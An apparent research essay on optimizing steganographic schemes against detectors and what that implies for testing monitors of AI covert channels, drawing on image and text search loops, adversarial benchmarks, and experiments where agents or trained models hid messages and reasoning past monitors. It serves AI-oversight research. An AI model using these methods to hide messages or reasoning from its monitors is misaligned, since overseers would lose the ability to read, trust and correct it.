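The searches in the image experiments adjusted numbers, such as the penalty for changing a particular coefficient. A language model can rewrite the formula that produces those numbers or revise a hiding method described in ordinary words, and it can make large changes in one step. Two research groups in Shanghai have built systems that work this way, one for images and one for text. The image system provides better evidence on overfitting because its designers trained new detectors on the messages it produced.

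### Rewriting a program with GPT-4o

Wu and Wang used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to revise short programs that calculate the penalty for changing each pixel. They ran a separate search starting from each of three hand-designed schemes for uncompressed images: WOW, HILL and S-UNIWARD (a version of UNIWARD). They left the rest of the embedding software unchanged, so GPT-4o controlled only where in an image the message was likely to go.

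In each round, the loop picks an existing program. It favors programs with high scores and, when scores are tied, shorter ones, because long programs are more likely to contain errors. It then prompts GPT-4o for four new versions and throws out any that don't run.

The remaining programs go through two stages of testing. Stage 1 is a quick test that uses three copies of SRNet, one of the neural steganalyzers from the Backpack experiments. Wu and Wang trained one copy on messages made with WOW, one on HILL and one on S-UNIWARD. A program's score is the average detection error, P_E, of the three detectors, none of which was trained on messages made with the new program.

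Stage 2 is slow because it trains a new SRNet for each candidate on images made with that candidate. It first runs after ten rounds, then every five rounds after that. If there are ten or more candidates, it tests a random half of them to save computing time.

### A built-in guard against overfitting

A program can do well in Stage 1 just because its changes look unfamiliar to detectors trained on WOW, HILL and S-UNIWARD. Stage 2 exposes this by training a new detector on thousands of examples. The loop then empties its collection of programs and refills it with those that did about as well as the starting scheme or better, so later programs aren't based on overfitted ones.

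When a program does well in Stage 1 and badly in Stage 2, the loop also adds the detector trained on that program's images to the Stage 1 pool. Later programs that rely on the same weakness are then tested against a detector that has learned to spot it. The min-max protocol also keeps using old detectors, but it scores an image by the detector that rates it most suspicious, while Wu and Wang take the average.

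Averaging P_E across detectors weakens the guard. Suppose the three original detectors each have a P_E of 0.30 on program A, and a newly added detector has a P_E of 0.05. A's average is 0.24, so it ranks above program B, which has a P_E of 0.22 on all four detectors. A ranks higher even though the new detector catches nearly all of its messages. Stage 2 should still reject A, so the main drawback of averaging is that the loop wastes rounds revising programs that will fail.

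Wu and Wang report how hard it is for a retrained SRNet to detect messages hidden by their final programs, but not the programs' Stage 1 scores or how many detectors joined the pool. The drop from Stage 1 to Stage 2 would have directly measured overfitting by showing how much of the programs' initial advantage retraining removed. Tang and colleagues measured a similar drop when they retrained their detector.

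### Gains that remain after retraining

In July 2026, the same laboratory published a follow-up, *Code-Level Cost Function Generation for Spatial Image Steganography* (Wang, Yi and Wu, 2026). Its system gave GPT-4o advice from a collection of 228 papers on steganography and from a growing file of notes on changes that had worked earlier in the search. Program code is a poor query for finding passages in research papers, so the system first translates each program into a list of concepts, such as detecting texture or smoothing costs, and looks those up.

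Wang and colleagues tested their own programs and the 2025 ones on two collections of 10,000 images: BOSSBase, which the searches had used, and BOWS2, which they had not. For each program, they trained a new SRNet on images made with it. The table gives P_E at a payload of 0.4 bits per pixel.

| Image collection | Starting scheme | Hand-designed original | 2025 program | 2026 program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
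| BOSSBase | WOW | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.142 |
| BOSSBase | HILL | 0.157 | 0.165 | 0.204 |
| BOSSBase | S-UNIWARD | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.159 |
| BOWS2 | WOW | 0.161 | 0.219 | 0.234 |
| BOWS2 | HILL | 0.252 | 0.274 | 0.348 |
| BOWS2 | S-UNIWARD | 0.193 | 0.219 | 0.254 |

Every program was harder to detect than the scheme it came from, including at payloads of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. But some of the 2025 gains on BOSSBase are small. The program based on HILL gained 0.008, and with 4,000 test images, two measurements of the same detection error would typically differ by about 0.006 by chance. The loop also chose its programs by their results on BOSSBase, so luck may have inflated the chosen programs' results there.

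All six programs gained more on BOWS2 than on BOSSBase, even though the loops didn't use BOWS2 to choose which programs to keep. The programs therefore don't seem to be overfitted to one set of images. Backpack's optimized costs, by contrast, worked badly on images from a new source.

The programs may still be overfitted to the detector. Both studies used only SRNet in the original pool, the Stage 2 detectors and the final tests. In the Backpack experiments, only detectors of other designs revealed that the messages were far from undetectable. Nobody has run a comparable check on GPT-4o's programs, and Wang and colleagues leave tests with a wider range of steganalyzers to future work.

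Overfitting is probably milder here than in Backpack because the searches were small. Wang and colleagues report that the 2025 loop found its best programs after generating 100 to 240, and that only 20 to 36 percent of its programs ran. Each search therefore scored roughly 35 to 60 working programs. If one program in 500 hit a very large blind spot in SRNet, a search of 50 independent programs would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding such a program.

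Some of the programs also stayed very close to the originals. The 2025 program based on HILL differs from it only in how it smooths the costs. The one based on S-UNIWARD makes more changes, including a ban on brightening pixels that are already nearly white. That ban creates a sharp boundary, and a sharp boundary made HUGO detectable. A retrained SRNet would probably detect an obvious trace of the boundary, but SRNet might not measure the right thing.

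The table also shows that a search can produce an easier test than an existing hand-designed scheme. On BOSSBase, the 2025 program based on WOW had a P_E of 0.139, while the unmodified HILL had 0.157, so the program's messages were easier to detect. Wu and Wang acknowledge that their programs do not beat all existing schemes. An optimized scheme should therefore be compared with the best hand-designed scheme available, as well as with the one the search started from.

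### Auto-Stega and its library of strategies

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Stega*, built a loop for text. Instead of programs, it keeps a library of strategies, which are short descriptions of ways to hide information. Language models do most of the work:

- a writer produces a text with a hidden message
- a detection model estimates the probability that the text hides something and explains its estimate
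- a scorer decides whether the text meets the requirements
- a summarizer turns successful changes into new strategies
- a decoder recovers the message, using the same strategy as the writer

Another component searches the web for published methods and adds the promising ones to the library. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the writer, scorer and decoder, and GPT-4o was the summarizer.

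The system started without a strategy and built its library during a warm-up of 150 rounds on 50 requests. When one text scored better than another, the summarizer described what had made the difference and added that description to the library. The system filed each strategy under the evaluation the text had received, so that if a later text got a similar evaluation, it could look up what had helped before. It could also combine several good strategies into a new one.

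After the warm-up, the system ran five more rounds for each request in collections of news items, film reviews and tweets. The researchers then froze the library and generated new texts for the final tests. This was good practice, because the strategies were not tested on the same texts that had given them high scores. However, the covers came from the same collections, so the library may already have been adapted to them.

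The version published by the Association for Computational Linguistics, *Auto-Stega* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), gives the formula for the score:

S = 0.25 × D + 0.20 × (F + M + K) + 0.15 × R

Each part runs from 1 to 10. D = 1 + 9 × (1 − p), where p is the detection model's estimated probability that the text hides something, so D is higher when p is lower. F compares how predictable the text and its cover are to a language model, M compares their meaning, and K compares their statistics. R is higher for larger payloads.

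A strategy needs a score of at least 8.5, which it can reach without evading the monitor in the loop. If a text got 10 on the four parts of the score other than detection, it would reach 8.5 even if the detection model rated it 67 percent likely to hide a message.

The formula also leaves out decoding. Zhou and colleagues state that the decoder recovers the messages accurately, but none of their results tables includes a decoding rate. This is a serious omission, because a text with no recoverable message can easily pass a monitor.

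### Near-guessing results in Auto-Stega

Zhou and colleagues tested the final texts with three steganalyzers that were not used in the loop. They trained the steganalyzers on 10,000 pairs of a cover and a text with a hidden message, and tested them on another 1,000 pairs. The three were right 49.7, 51.7 and 52.4 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers report an average improvement of 1.6 percent over the best earlier method. The published version replaces one steganalyzer with another, which was right 51.1 percent of the time, and gives an average improvement of 1.2 percent.

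The steganalyzers had plenty of examples to learn from but did little better than guessing on both this method and the earlier ones, which makes these accuracies less impressive than they would be alone. The published version compares all four methods using LS-CNN, the steganalyzer it dropped from the main test. The numbers are the percentage of texts that LS-CNN classified correctly.

| Method | Low payload | High payload |
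| --- | --- | --- |
| ADG | 52.05 | 53.96 |
| Discop | 51.90 | 53.05 |
| LLM-Stega | 52.35 | 53.35 |
| Auto-Stega | 51.47 | 51.67 |

Auto-Stega does best in both columns, but it beats Discop by only 0.4 and 1.4 points. If each number comes from 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 texts, chance alone would typically shift it by about 1 point and the gap between two methods by about 1.6 points. The average gains of 1.2 and 1.6 percent are similar in size to this chance variation. Zhou and colleagues ran significance tests on the predictability of the texts but not on detection.

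The ADG results suggest a deeper problem with the steganalyzers. ADG is a hand-designed method, and at high payloads the average perplexity of its news texts (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts them) was more than nine times that of the covers. The sample that Zhou and colleagues print is ungrammatical. A few extreme texts may have inflated the average, but a competent detector should still catch many of these texts easily. LS-CNN was right only 54 percent of the time. It probably learned very little about how the two kinds of text differ, in which case its failure to catch Auto-Stega's texts is not informative either.

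Even if the improvement is real, the strategies may not have caused it. At high payloads, Auto-Stega can use a separate, human-designed encoding algorithm that chooses each word using probabilities from GPT-2, a small language model. The loop does not revise this algorithm. To see how much it contributed, Zhou and colleagues kept the algorithm but stopped updating the library after three rounds. The resulting texts still differed from the covers in predictability by about 35 percent less than texts from the best earlier method, and the full system improved on this by about another 8 percent. The researchers conclude that the encoding algorithm accounts for most of the gains at high payloads.

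That experiment measured text quality, not detection, so it doesn't show how much the strategies helped evade the steganalyzers. A more useful comparison would run Auto-Stega with the encoding algorithm but no library, then with the library but no algorithm, and test both with detectors that can catch ADG.

Auto-Stega also can't show how well its messages transfer from one monitor to another, because Zhou and colleagues don't report the detection model's miss rate on the final texts or its false-alarm rate on clean ones. If the detection model caught half the messages and the steganalyzers caught almost none, the steganalyzers would be weaker monitors, and the loop would not have overfitted to the detection model.

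### Loops against language-model monitors

Developers increasingly use language models as monitors, so the most relevant experiment would optimize text against one such monitor and then measure how often a different one misses it. No published experiment appears to do this, though several studies include parts of it.

In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), Skaf and colleagues trained models under pressure from fixed string-matching monitors. They call these monitors much less sophisticated than those developers might use in practice, and suggest trying small language classifiers next, as a middle ground between string matching and full language-model monitors. Even with string-matching monitors, the models sometimes came up with encodings that the researchers found hard to predict.

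Other studies use language-model monitors but don't search for encodings that evade them. In a second set of experiments, Tailor and colleagues collected 19,200 texts from six language models, with each model serving as writer, decoder and monitor. The researchers supplied all eight encoding rules, and no model revised a rule in response to a monitor's score. The results therefore show how suspicious particular hand-designed schemes look to monitors, but not what happens when a model revises a scheme to avoid detection.

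Schulz and colleagues trained models against a language model's rating, but the schemes the models designed themselves contained hardly any hidden content that a second monitor could miss.

In the closest experiment, by Dineen and colleagues, pairs of agents adapted to each other over 60 rounds while GPT-5.6 Sol screened every message. A rejected message earned the pair nothing, so the agents had a reason to avoid whatever this monitor would reject. In the ten games where Sol was also the sender, the monitor approved every final message. This shows that agents can adapt successfully under a fixed language-model monitor, but no other monitor read the messages, so there is no evidence on whether they would pass a different one.

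The results for other senders suggest why a second monitor would have been useful. Sol was both the receiver and the monitor in every game. The table shows the share of final messages that passed both the monitor and some simple format rules.

| Sender | Developer | Final messages delivered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 94% |
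| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 10% |

OpenAI's monitor passed nearly every message from OpenAI's models and rejected more from Anthropic's. It may have favored writing that resembled its own, which would fit the bias that Goel and colleagues found in models that judge other models. Or the Claude models may have signaled more clumsily, making their messages more suspicious. Screening the same messages with a Claude model would help separate these explanations. If the Claude model rejected many of Sol's messages, part of Sol's success would be specific to OpenAI's monitor.

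Dineen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Mathew and colleagues (2025) that works much like a search loop. Separate learner models read batches of labeled results and rewrote the instructions that the communicating agents followed. Strategies optimized against paraphrasing, in which another model rewords each message before delivery, could survive it. But paraphrasing disrupts messages rather than detecting them, so this result does not show whether a strategy that fools one monitor would fool another.

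For now, estimates of transfer between language-model monitors have to rely on the image experiments and on how often language models make the same mistakes when judging other kinds of text, though neither closely matches the monitoring setting.

The existing loops also draw heavily on human ideas. Wu and Wang began with three hand-designed schemes, Wang and colleagues added 228 papers, and Auto-Stega searches the web for published methods. The schemes they produce probably depend less on one detector's quirks than Backpack's images do, because the underlying ideas were not developed against that detector. But this reliance on human ideas also makes the loops less likely to find schemes people would not have thought of, which is one of the main reasons to run them.

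Both image studies used GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models at writing code, and more capable models may behave differently. In Dineen and colleagues' experiment, Sol and Terra formed working channels in all ten of their games. Most of Luna's messages got through, but its receiver did no better than guessing. A loop with a stronger proposer might find schemes that are harder for every monitor to catch, or it might just find the weaknesses of its target monitor faster.

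## Language benchmarks built to defeat a particular model

Between about 2018 and 2021, researchers who tested language models had a similar problem. Models scored so well on standard benchmarks, the question sets used to compare them, that the results no longer separated good models from better ones. Several groups responded by building tests from questions that one particular model got wrong. Researchers then ran other models on the same tests, and the results are the largest body of evidence on how far questions selected to be hard for one language model are also hard for others. The models were small by today's standards, and researchers had to train each one on examples of the task.

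### Filtering against a model

One method, adversarial filtering, generates many candidate items and keeps those that a model gets wrong. *SWAG* (2018) used it to build a test of common sense in which a model reads the caption of a video clip and picks what happens next from four endings. One ending is the real next caption, and a language model wrote the other three. In each round, the builders trained a filter to tell real endings from machine-written ones, then replaced the machine-written endings it recognized most easily. They were in effect searching for machine-written text that a detector would classify as human, which is closer to a search for hidden messages than most benchmarks are. The filter combined four simple models of style, and its accuracy fell from 60 percent to near chance.

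*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best models had scored below 60 percent on the test, but BERT, a stronger model from Google, soon scored over 86 percent, close to the 88 percent that people managed. Much of what BERT had learned was the style of the endings, which had passed the filter but still carried obvious traces of their origin. BERT scored 74.8 percent when it saw only the endings and not the caption, and 60.4 percent when the words in each ending were also in random order. Guessing would give 25 percent.

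Zellers and colleagues then built a new test, with the large version of BERT as the filter and a better language model to generate the endings. The generator mattered because a filter can only select from what it produces. Filtering never got BERT's accuracy below about 75 percent with endings from the old generator, but accuracy fell below 30 percent with the new one.

The finished test was hard for every model tested. BERT-Large did best, with 47.3 percent, even though it had been the filter. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 41.7 percent, and a model that had scored 59 percent on the older test scored 33.3 percent. People scored 95.6 percent. The difficulty transferred very well, but only to models no stronger than the filter, and the older test had become easy when a stronger model arrived.

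### Writing questions until the model errs

In the other method, a person writes a question, sees the model's answer immediately, and tries again until the model gets one wrong.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this method for natural language inference, where a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or neither. In the first round, writers had up to five tries to fool BERT-Large. The test kept only questions that fooled it, so BERT-Large scored 0. RoBERTa, Facebook's improved version of BERT, scored 47.6 percent after training on the same data, compared with above 90 percent on ordinary questions. Guessing would give 33 percent, so RoBERTa lost about three-quarters of its lead over guessing. Some of that loss may have come from the passages, which were longer than in older tests, rather than from the selection of questions.

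In the second round, the writers targeted a group of RoBERTa models, which scored 19.3 percent on the new questions. BERT, which is weaker on ordinary questions, scored 28.9 percent. Both scores are below chance, so the questions exploited weaknesses shared by both kinds of model, but they lowered the RoBERTa models' score more.

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, offer a cleaner comparison because they collected three sets of reading questions in the same way, each against a different model: BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa. BiDAF was an older and weaker design than the other two. They trained each model afresh ten times on ordinary questions and tested it on all three sets. The table shows the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

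| Model tested | Ordinary questions | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiDAF | 57 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| BERT | 75 | 46 | 24 | 17 |
| RoBERTa | 73 | 49 | 31 | 16 |

The copy of each model that the question writers had worked against scored 0 on the questions written to defeat it. Newly trained copies of the same model scored 12 to 24 percent, so some of the difficulty was specific to a single training run. BERT and RoBERTa could still answer nearly half of the questions that had defeated BiDAF. But BERT and RoBERTa are closely related, and questions written against one were almost as hard for the other. Both scored 57 to 58 points lower on questions written against RoBERTa than on ordinary questions. On questions written against BERT, BERT's score fell by a little over 50 points and RoBERTa's by about 42.

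Bartolo and colleagues also trained the models on all three kinds of adversarial question together with the ordinary ones. Scores rose a lot, but BERT still did slightly better than RoBERTa on the questions written against RoBERTa, and RoBERTa did slightly better on those written against BERT. Similarly, in the image experiments, retraining a detector of the targeted design did not remove its particular weakness.

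Questions meant to fool a model may be harder because the writers tried to fool it or because only the questions that succeeded were kept. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, separated these effects by assigning writers at random to two groups. One group earned a bonus for each question that fooled a model, and the other wrote questions with no model involved. RoBERTa gave exactly correct answers to 32.7 percent of the questions written without a model, 28.6 percent of a random sample from writers trying to fool BERT, and 7.3 percent of the questions that did fool BERT. Most of the added difficulty therefore came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model.

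### Harder tests with unreliable rankings

A test can be harder for every model and still be unfair to some of them. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, with 18 models and four existing benchmarks. They used each model in turn to filter the benchmarks, removing the questions that simple classifiers could answer from that model's internal representation of the text. Then they tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

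Stronger filters produced harder tests for nearly every model. On one benchmark, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering, and none scored above 45 percent after filtering with the strongest model. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, when it and the filter came from the same pretrained model. Phang and colleagues note that some instability is expected when all the scores are close together, since a few questions can then change a model's rank. That wouldn't explain why models consistently fell on tests filtered with a related model. They advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that helped build it.

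Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark, because a new model can score well by making fewer errors than the old one or just by making different ones.

The same could happen with monitors. Suppose monitors A and B are tested on the same 100 hidden messages, and each misses 10, but both miss only two of the same ones. If a researcher builds a new test from the 10 messages A missed, A will catch none of them and B will catch eight. B will look far better, although the two monitors are equally good on the full set.

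Bowman and Dahl also warn that if a test keeps only the questions a model gets wrong, it stops covering what the model does well. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, which compared test sets of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT, probably because BERT was good at dates. Similarly, a monitor could pass a test made only of optimized messages and still miss a crude scheme that the target monitor would have caught easily.

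Bowman and Dahl instead suggest competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid examples that defeat each of several systems. A researcher could compare monitors this way by running the same search separately against each one, with the same payload and number of rounds.

### Selection for faulty items

When a model's answer differs from the official one, either the model is wrong or the item is faulty. A procedure that keeps every item where the two differ will therefore keep some faulty items. As models improve, they get fewer of the sound items wrong but still disagree with the official answers to the faulty ones, so faulty items make up a growing share of what the procedure keeps.

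Bartolo and colleagues gave each question to three people who had not written it, and counted it as answerable if at least one of them gave the expected answer. The answerable share fell as the models got stronger, from 88 percent for questions written to defeat BiDAF to 85 percent for BERT and 83 percent for RoBERTa. Some of the rejected questions may have been valid but difficult. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with stronger models selected more items whose labels people had disagreed about, though they could not tell whether these items were mislabeled, ambiguous or just hard.

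Faulty items can be very common before anyone checks them. In the work by Nie and colleagues, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.5 percent of all examples, but other people confirmed a model error in only about half of those cases, or 9.5 percent of all examples. In one part of the test that Zellers and colleagues built, people at first scored only 60 percent because many of the "wrong" endings were plausible. After reviewers replaced those endings, people scored 94 percent, and BERT's accuracy also rose.

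Automatic attacks may be worse than human writers in this respect. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) used programs to alter test sentences until a model misjudged them. When the task was to judge whether a text is positive or negative, the attacks succeeded 63 percent of the time on average. Human reviewers then rejected about 86 percent of the altered texts, and the success rate fell to 6 percent.

Faulty items also distort the evidence on transfer. If a question's official answer is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question seems hard for models in general. This could explain some of RoBERTa's failures on the questions that had fooled BERT. It can't explain all of them, because RoBERTa's score on such questions rose from 7.3 to 49.2 percent after it was trained on others of the same kind, and a model can't learn to predict random mistakes.

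### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* is the best-known recent test of this kind. It contains 2,500 expert questions that Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. Experts submitted questions, and only those that defeated the leading models of the time went on to human review. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, from which the organizers chose the final set. The models tested at release, which date from around the start of 2025, scored between 2.7 and 13.4 percent. Those scores are no guide to what current models can do.

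FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using human experts and an AI system that searches the scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent, while the other 20 percent depended on interpretation. Scale AI later did its own check and put the error rate at 18 percent. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

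Ríos attributes the high error rate to the rule that a question had to defeat the models. As a rough illustration, if 4 percent of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and the models disagreed with all of these, 2,800 of the 13,000 questions that got through would be faulty, or more than one in five. Human reviewers should have removed them, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

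Selection is probably not the only cause, because very hard questions are also hard to check. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts audited six physics benchmarks and found wrong official answers, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in every one. After the experts corrected the tests or removed the bad items, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got at least one right answer in four tries on more than 90 percent of the questions in each benchmark. The faults had made strong models look much weaker than they were.

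### From wrong answers to missed messages

Some messages get past the monitor because they contain nothing for a receiver to read, and these are the counterpart of faulty benchmark questions. Suppose a search loop has no decoding check and produces 1,000 messages, of which 100 are empty. If the monitor flags 5 percent of clean text and misses 10 percent of the working messages, it will pass 90 working messages and about 95 empty ones, so more than half of its apparent misses will be empty. A better monitor that misses only 2 percent of the working messages will pass 18 of them and the same 95 empty ones, so 84 percent of its apparent misses will be empty.

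Testing the messages on a held-out monitor wouldn't reveal the problem. If that monitor also flags 5 percent of clean text, it will let through about 95 of the 100 empty messages, and a careless researcher will conclude that the messages are hard for monitors in general.

This fault is much easier to fix in hidden messages than in exam questions. An expert may need hours to check a chemistry answer, but a program given the payload can immediately check whether the receiver recovered it. Human reviewers are still useful for catching a different fault, text too strange to resemble an ordinary cover.

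The comparison is weaker for scoring. Each benchmark question has an official answer, so a model's answer is right or wrong regardless of how it answers other questions. Whether a monitor misses a message also depends on where its operator sets the threshold. A monitor that flags everything would get a perfect score on a test made only of hidden messages, whereas a model that always picks the same option would do poorly on a multiple-choice test with the right answers in random positions. A set of optimized messages therefore needs clean covers of the same kind to be a complete test.

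The test by Zellers and colleagues needs no threshold because, in each question, the model only has to choose among one human-written ending and three machine-written ones. Researchers could test monitors similarly by showing them a clean text and a text with a hidden message and asking which one contains the message. This would measure how well a monitor can tell the two apart, but not how many messages it would miss at the threshold its operators use.

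The benchmarks also involve less optimization than a search loop may apply. The writers in Nie and colleagues' study needed about six tries on average to fool the model, and half the time three or fewer were enough. They were also writing ordinary sentences about ordinary passages. A search loop may try hundreds of schemes, building each on the last, so it has far more chances to find a rare blind spot. The benchmarks may therefore make transfer look better than it would be after a long search.

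The benchmarks selected single questions, while a search loop selects whole encoding schemes. A single question can defeat a model because of an accident in its training run, as Bartolo and colleagues' experiment with fresh copies showed. A scheme that gets 200 different messages past a monitor is less likely to have succeeded through such accidents, although it may still depend on a consistent quirk of the monitor.

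## Optimized messages compared with the channels AI systems form

Tests on other monitors can show that a message is hard to detect in general, but not that an AI system would ever send one like it. A good stand-in for a future AI channel would pass three tests:

- producibility: an AI system could write such messages, and its partner could read them
- cause: the scheme came about in much the same way as the AI channel would
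- pattern of misses: the same monitors miss both, and for the same reasons

How often monitors miss each kind of message, and why, matters most. If they miss both kinds equally often and for the same reasons, either kind works as a test, whatever its origin. But researchers can check this only for channels that present models form. For future models, they have to rely on indirect evidence about whether a model could produce such messages and what would cause it to.

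### What models can produce

*StegoBench* (2026) tests how well language models learn 18 known schemes for hiding messages in text. The models are trained on worked examples, a method called supervised fine-tuning. They did well on schemes that required only local choices between words. With the two most successful schemes, both of this kind, between 0.2 and 3.2 percent of the hidden bits were wrong. If such errors are independent, a 32-bit message would arrive intact 94 percent of the time at the lowest error rate and 35 percent at the highest.

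Schemes that depend on a text's structure, or on controlling the overall distribution of words, were far less reliable, and several collapsed during training. Perfectly secure schemes need precise control of that distribution, so a model that only writes text is unlikely to learn one this way. Larger models often did no better than small and mid-sized ones.

Passing on a known message is easier than working something out in hidden form, and *NEST* measures the two separately. In one experiment, 34 models had to hide a sequence of numbers that the researcher supplied. On the shortest sequences, Claude Opus 4.5 hid 92 percent of the numbers correctly and got 54 percent of the sequences entirely right, but it made no mistakes on sequences of eight single digits. Accuracy fell quickly as the sequences got longer, and almost no sequence of 16 or more digits was fully correct.

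In the other experiment, five models had to solve a problem and hide the working in an answer to an unrelated question. A trial counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, the monitor missed it, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it first wrote meaningless filler. The success rate was at most 0.11 in each of the 18 combinations of model and task, and zero in most. Filler helped more than hidden reasoning did. With filler, Claude Opus 4.6 solved every problem that it solved covertly and 128 others.

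Newer models show the same split, with one exception. When Schulz and colleagues tested eight models in July 2026 on answers to ordinary chat questions, several could hide supplied numbers accurately without making the monitor suspicious, but none could reason covertly. The exception was GPT-5.5 on the packing puzzle, where it was the only one of nine models to keep track of a hidden value for 24 steps. It got the final answer right 92 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent without any written working. Schulz and colleagues point out that records of AI agents' work are full of arbitrary choices like those in the puzzle, such as variable names in code. The puzzle may therefore be a better guide than the chat questions for monitors of coding agents.

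Training on worked examples led to more covert reasoning. Several models learned to do it in ordinary answers, but when they succeeded, they needed 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as for learning to hide a supplied message.

Prompting experiments may understate what models can do because some models refuse. Claude models often decline such tasks. In 6 of 644 trials in *NEST*, GPT-5.2 said it was refusing but still hid part of the sequence. The newest models in these studies are also behind the current best models.

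Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that a coding agent could build published steganography schemes with formal security guarantees when told to, but that separate agents rarely settled on exactly the same design without conferring. An agent that can run code can therefore produce an undetectable scheme, though a model that only writes text would struggle to do so.

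### Producibility of the two kinds of stand-in

Hand-designed schemes vary widely on this test. *NEST* includes two formatting schemes that a program applies perfectly, but every model tested fell far short of the required accuracy on both. In experiments by Schulz and colleagues, models handled some other formatting schemes well.

Even when a model can follow a rule, its texts differ from those a program would make. Tailor and colleagues collected 2,400 texts written under two rules that specify exactly where each part of the message goes. In 294 of them, the writer put something in the wrong place but the decoder still recovered the message. Program-made test messages contain no such slips, which a monitor might notice. Researchers can avoid this mismatch by having a model write the test messages.

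Whether a hidden message can be recovered depends on the model reading it as well as the model that wrote it. Tailor and colleagues gave the same 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, to three models. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. So a scheme that works between two copies of one model may be useless between models from different companies.

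Backpack's optimized images clearly fail the test if the sender is a model that only writes text, because a program made their many small numerical changes. Text loops such as Auto-Stega do better because language models write and read the messages. But those models work from a written description of the strategy, while an AI system that formed its own channel would have to carry the scheme in its memory or parameters. A search can come closer to such a channel by accepting only schemes that a fresh model can learn from a few examples and then use without the description.

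Messages that a model can produce are sometimes hard to detect even without a search. In *NEST*, Claude Opus 4.5 hid single-digit sequences with a simple hand-designed scheme and encoded 97 percent of the numbers correctly. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught only about one in a hundred of the sequences.

### Channels that form under pressure from a monitor

If a developer lowers a model's reward whenever a monitor flags its text, writing that helps with the task and gets past the monitor will become more common. After enough training, the model may be using a hidden channel. Selection could have the same effect without any penalty during training. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that the monitor flags least, a version that hides its messages is more likely to be released than one that sends them openly.

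A search loop run against the same monitor reproduces this cause, so overfitting to that monitor is not a defect. If the monitor has a large blind spot, training may find it just as the search does. Messages that exploit the blind spot are then a realistic test of that monitor, even if every other monitor would catch them.

Some evidence supports this account. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf and colleagues found that models trained under a simple string-matching monitor could develop encodings that passed it, and could extend them to strings the monitor had never penalized.

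A model can learn to use a channel without being rewarded directly for using it. Schulz and colleagues trained two models with a reward only for the final answer to a hidden problem, using the packing puzzle as cover and giving an encoding scheme in the prompt. The smaller model stayed at chance, but the larger one, with 397 billion parameters, was right every time by step 30 and had started encoding every intermediate value. Because the researchers supplied the scheme, this is stronger evidence that training can lead a model to adopt a channel than that it would invent one.

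A search can still start from a different point than training does. The existing loops begin with published schemes or draw on them, while training begins with the model's own habits. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications in a tone that depended on the applicant's nationality, and penalized any direct mention of nationality. The tone carried the information needed for the loan decision, but the untrained version of the model could read it just as well. They mention an earlier experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which a model went through a similar openly readable stage and developed a private code only after much more training. A search that starts from published schemes skips the readable stage, and some AI channels may never get beyond that stage.

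It is also unclear how much of this pressure exists. Schulz and colleagues suggest that present training may put little direct pressure on the text of a model's reasoning. If developers keep the monitor's verdicts out of training, optimizing messages against that monitor simulates a pressure that is mostly absent, apart from any selection between finished models.

### Channels that grow from shared experience

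Two agents that work together repeatedly may come to attach private meanings to ordinary phrases, as human colleagues do. Dineen and colleagues found that when agents had learned such meanings over many exchanges, a receiver without that shared history got almost no information from their messages.

If future channels grow from agents' experience, a search over single messages does not reproduce how they work. The search fixes an encoding scheme in advance, gives it to both sides, and checks whether the text looks suspicious. In a channel that grows from experience, the code is in the two agents' memories, and the text may contain nothing unusual. A longer search would lower the text's suspicion scores but would not make it more like such a channel.

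One reply is that a monitor reads only text, so if a phrase signals to the receiver which of four things happened, how the agents came to agree on that phrase can't affect whether the monitor flags it. I think this is right for a monitor that reads one message at a time, as long as the optimized messages are similar in payload and wording to the ones AI systems develop themselves.

The reply fails for a monitor that reads the whole exchange. Such a monitor could notice that certain wordings keep coming before certain actions, but separately optimized messages contain no such pattern.

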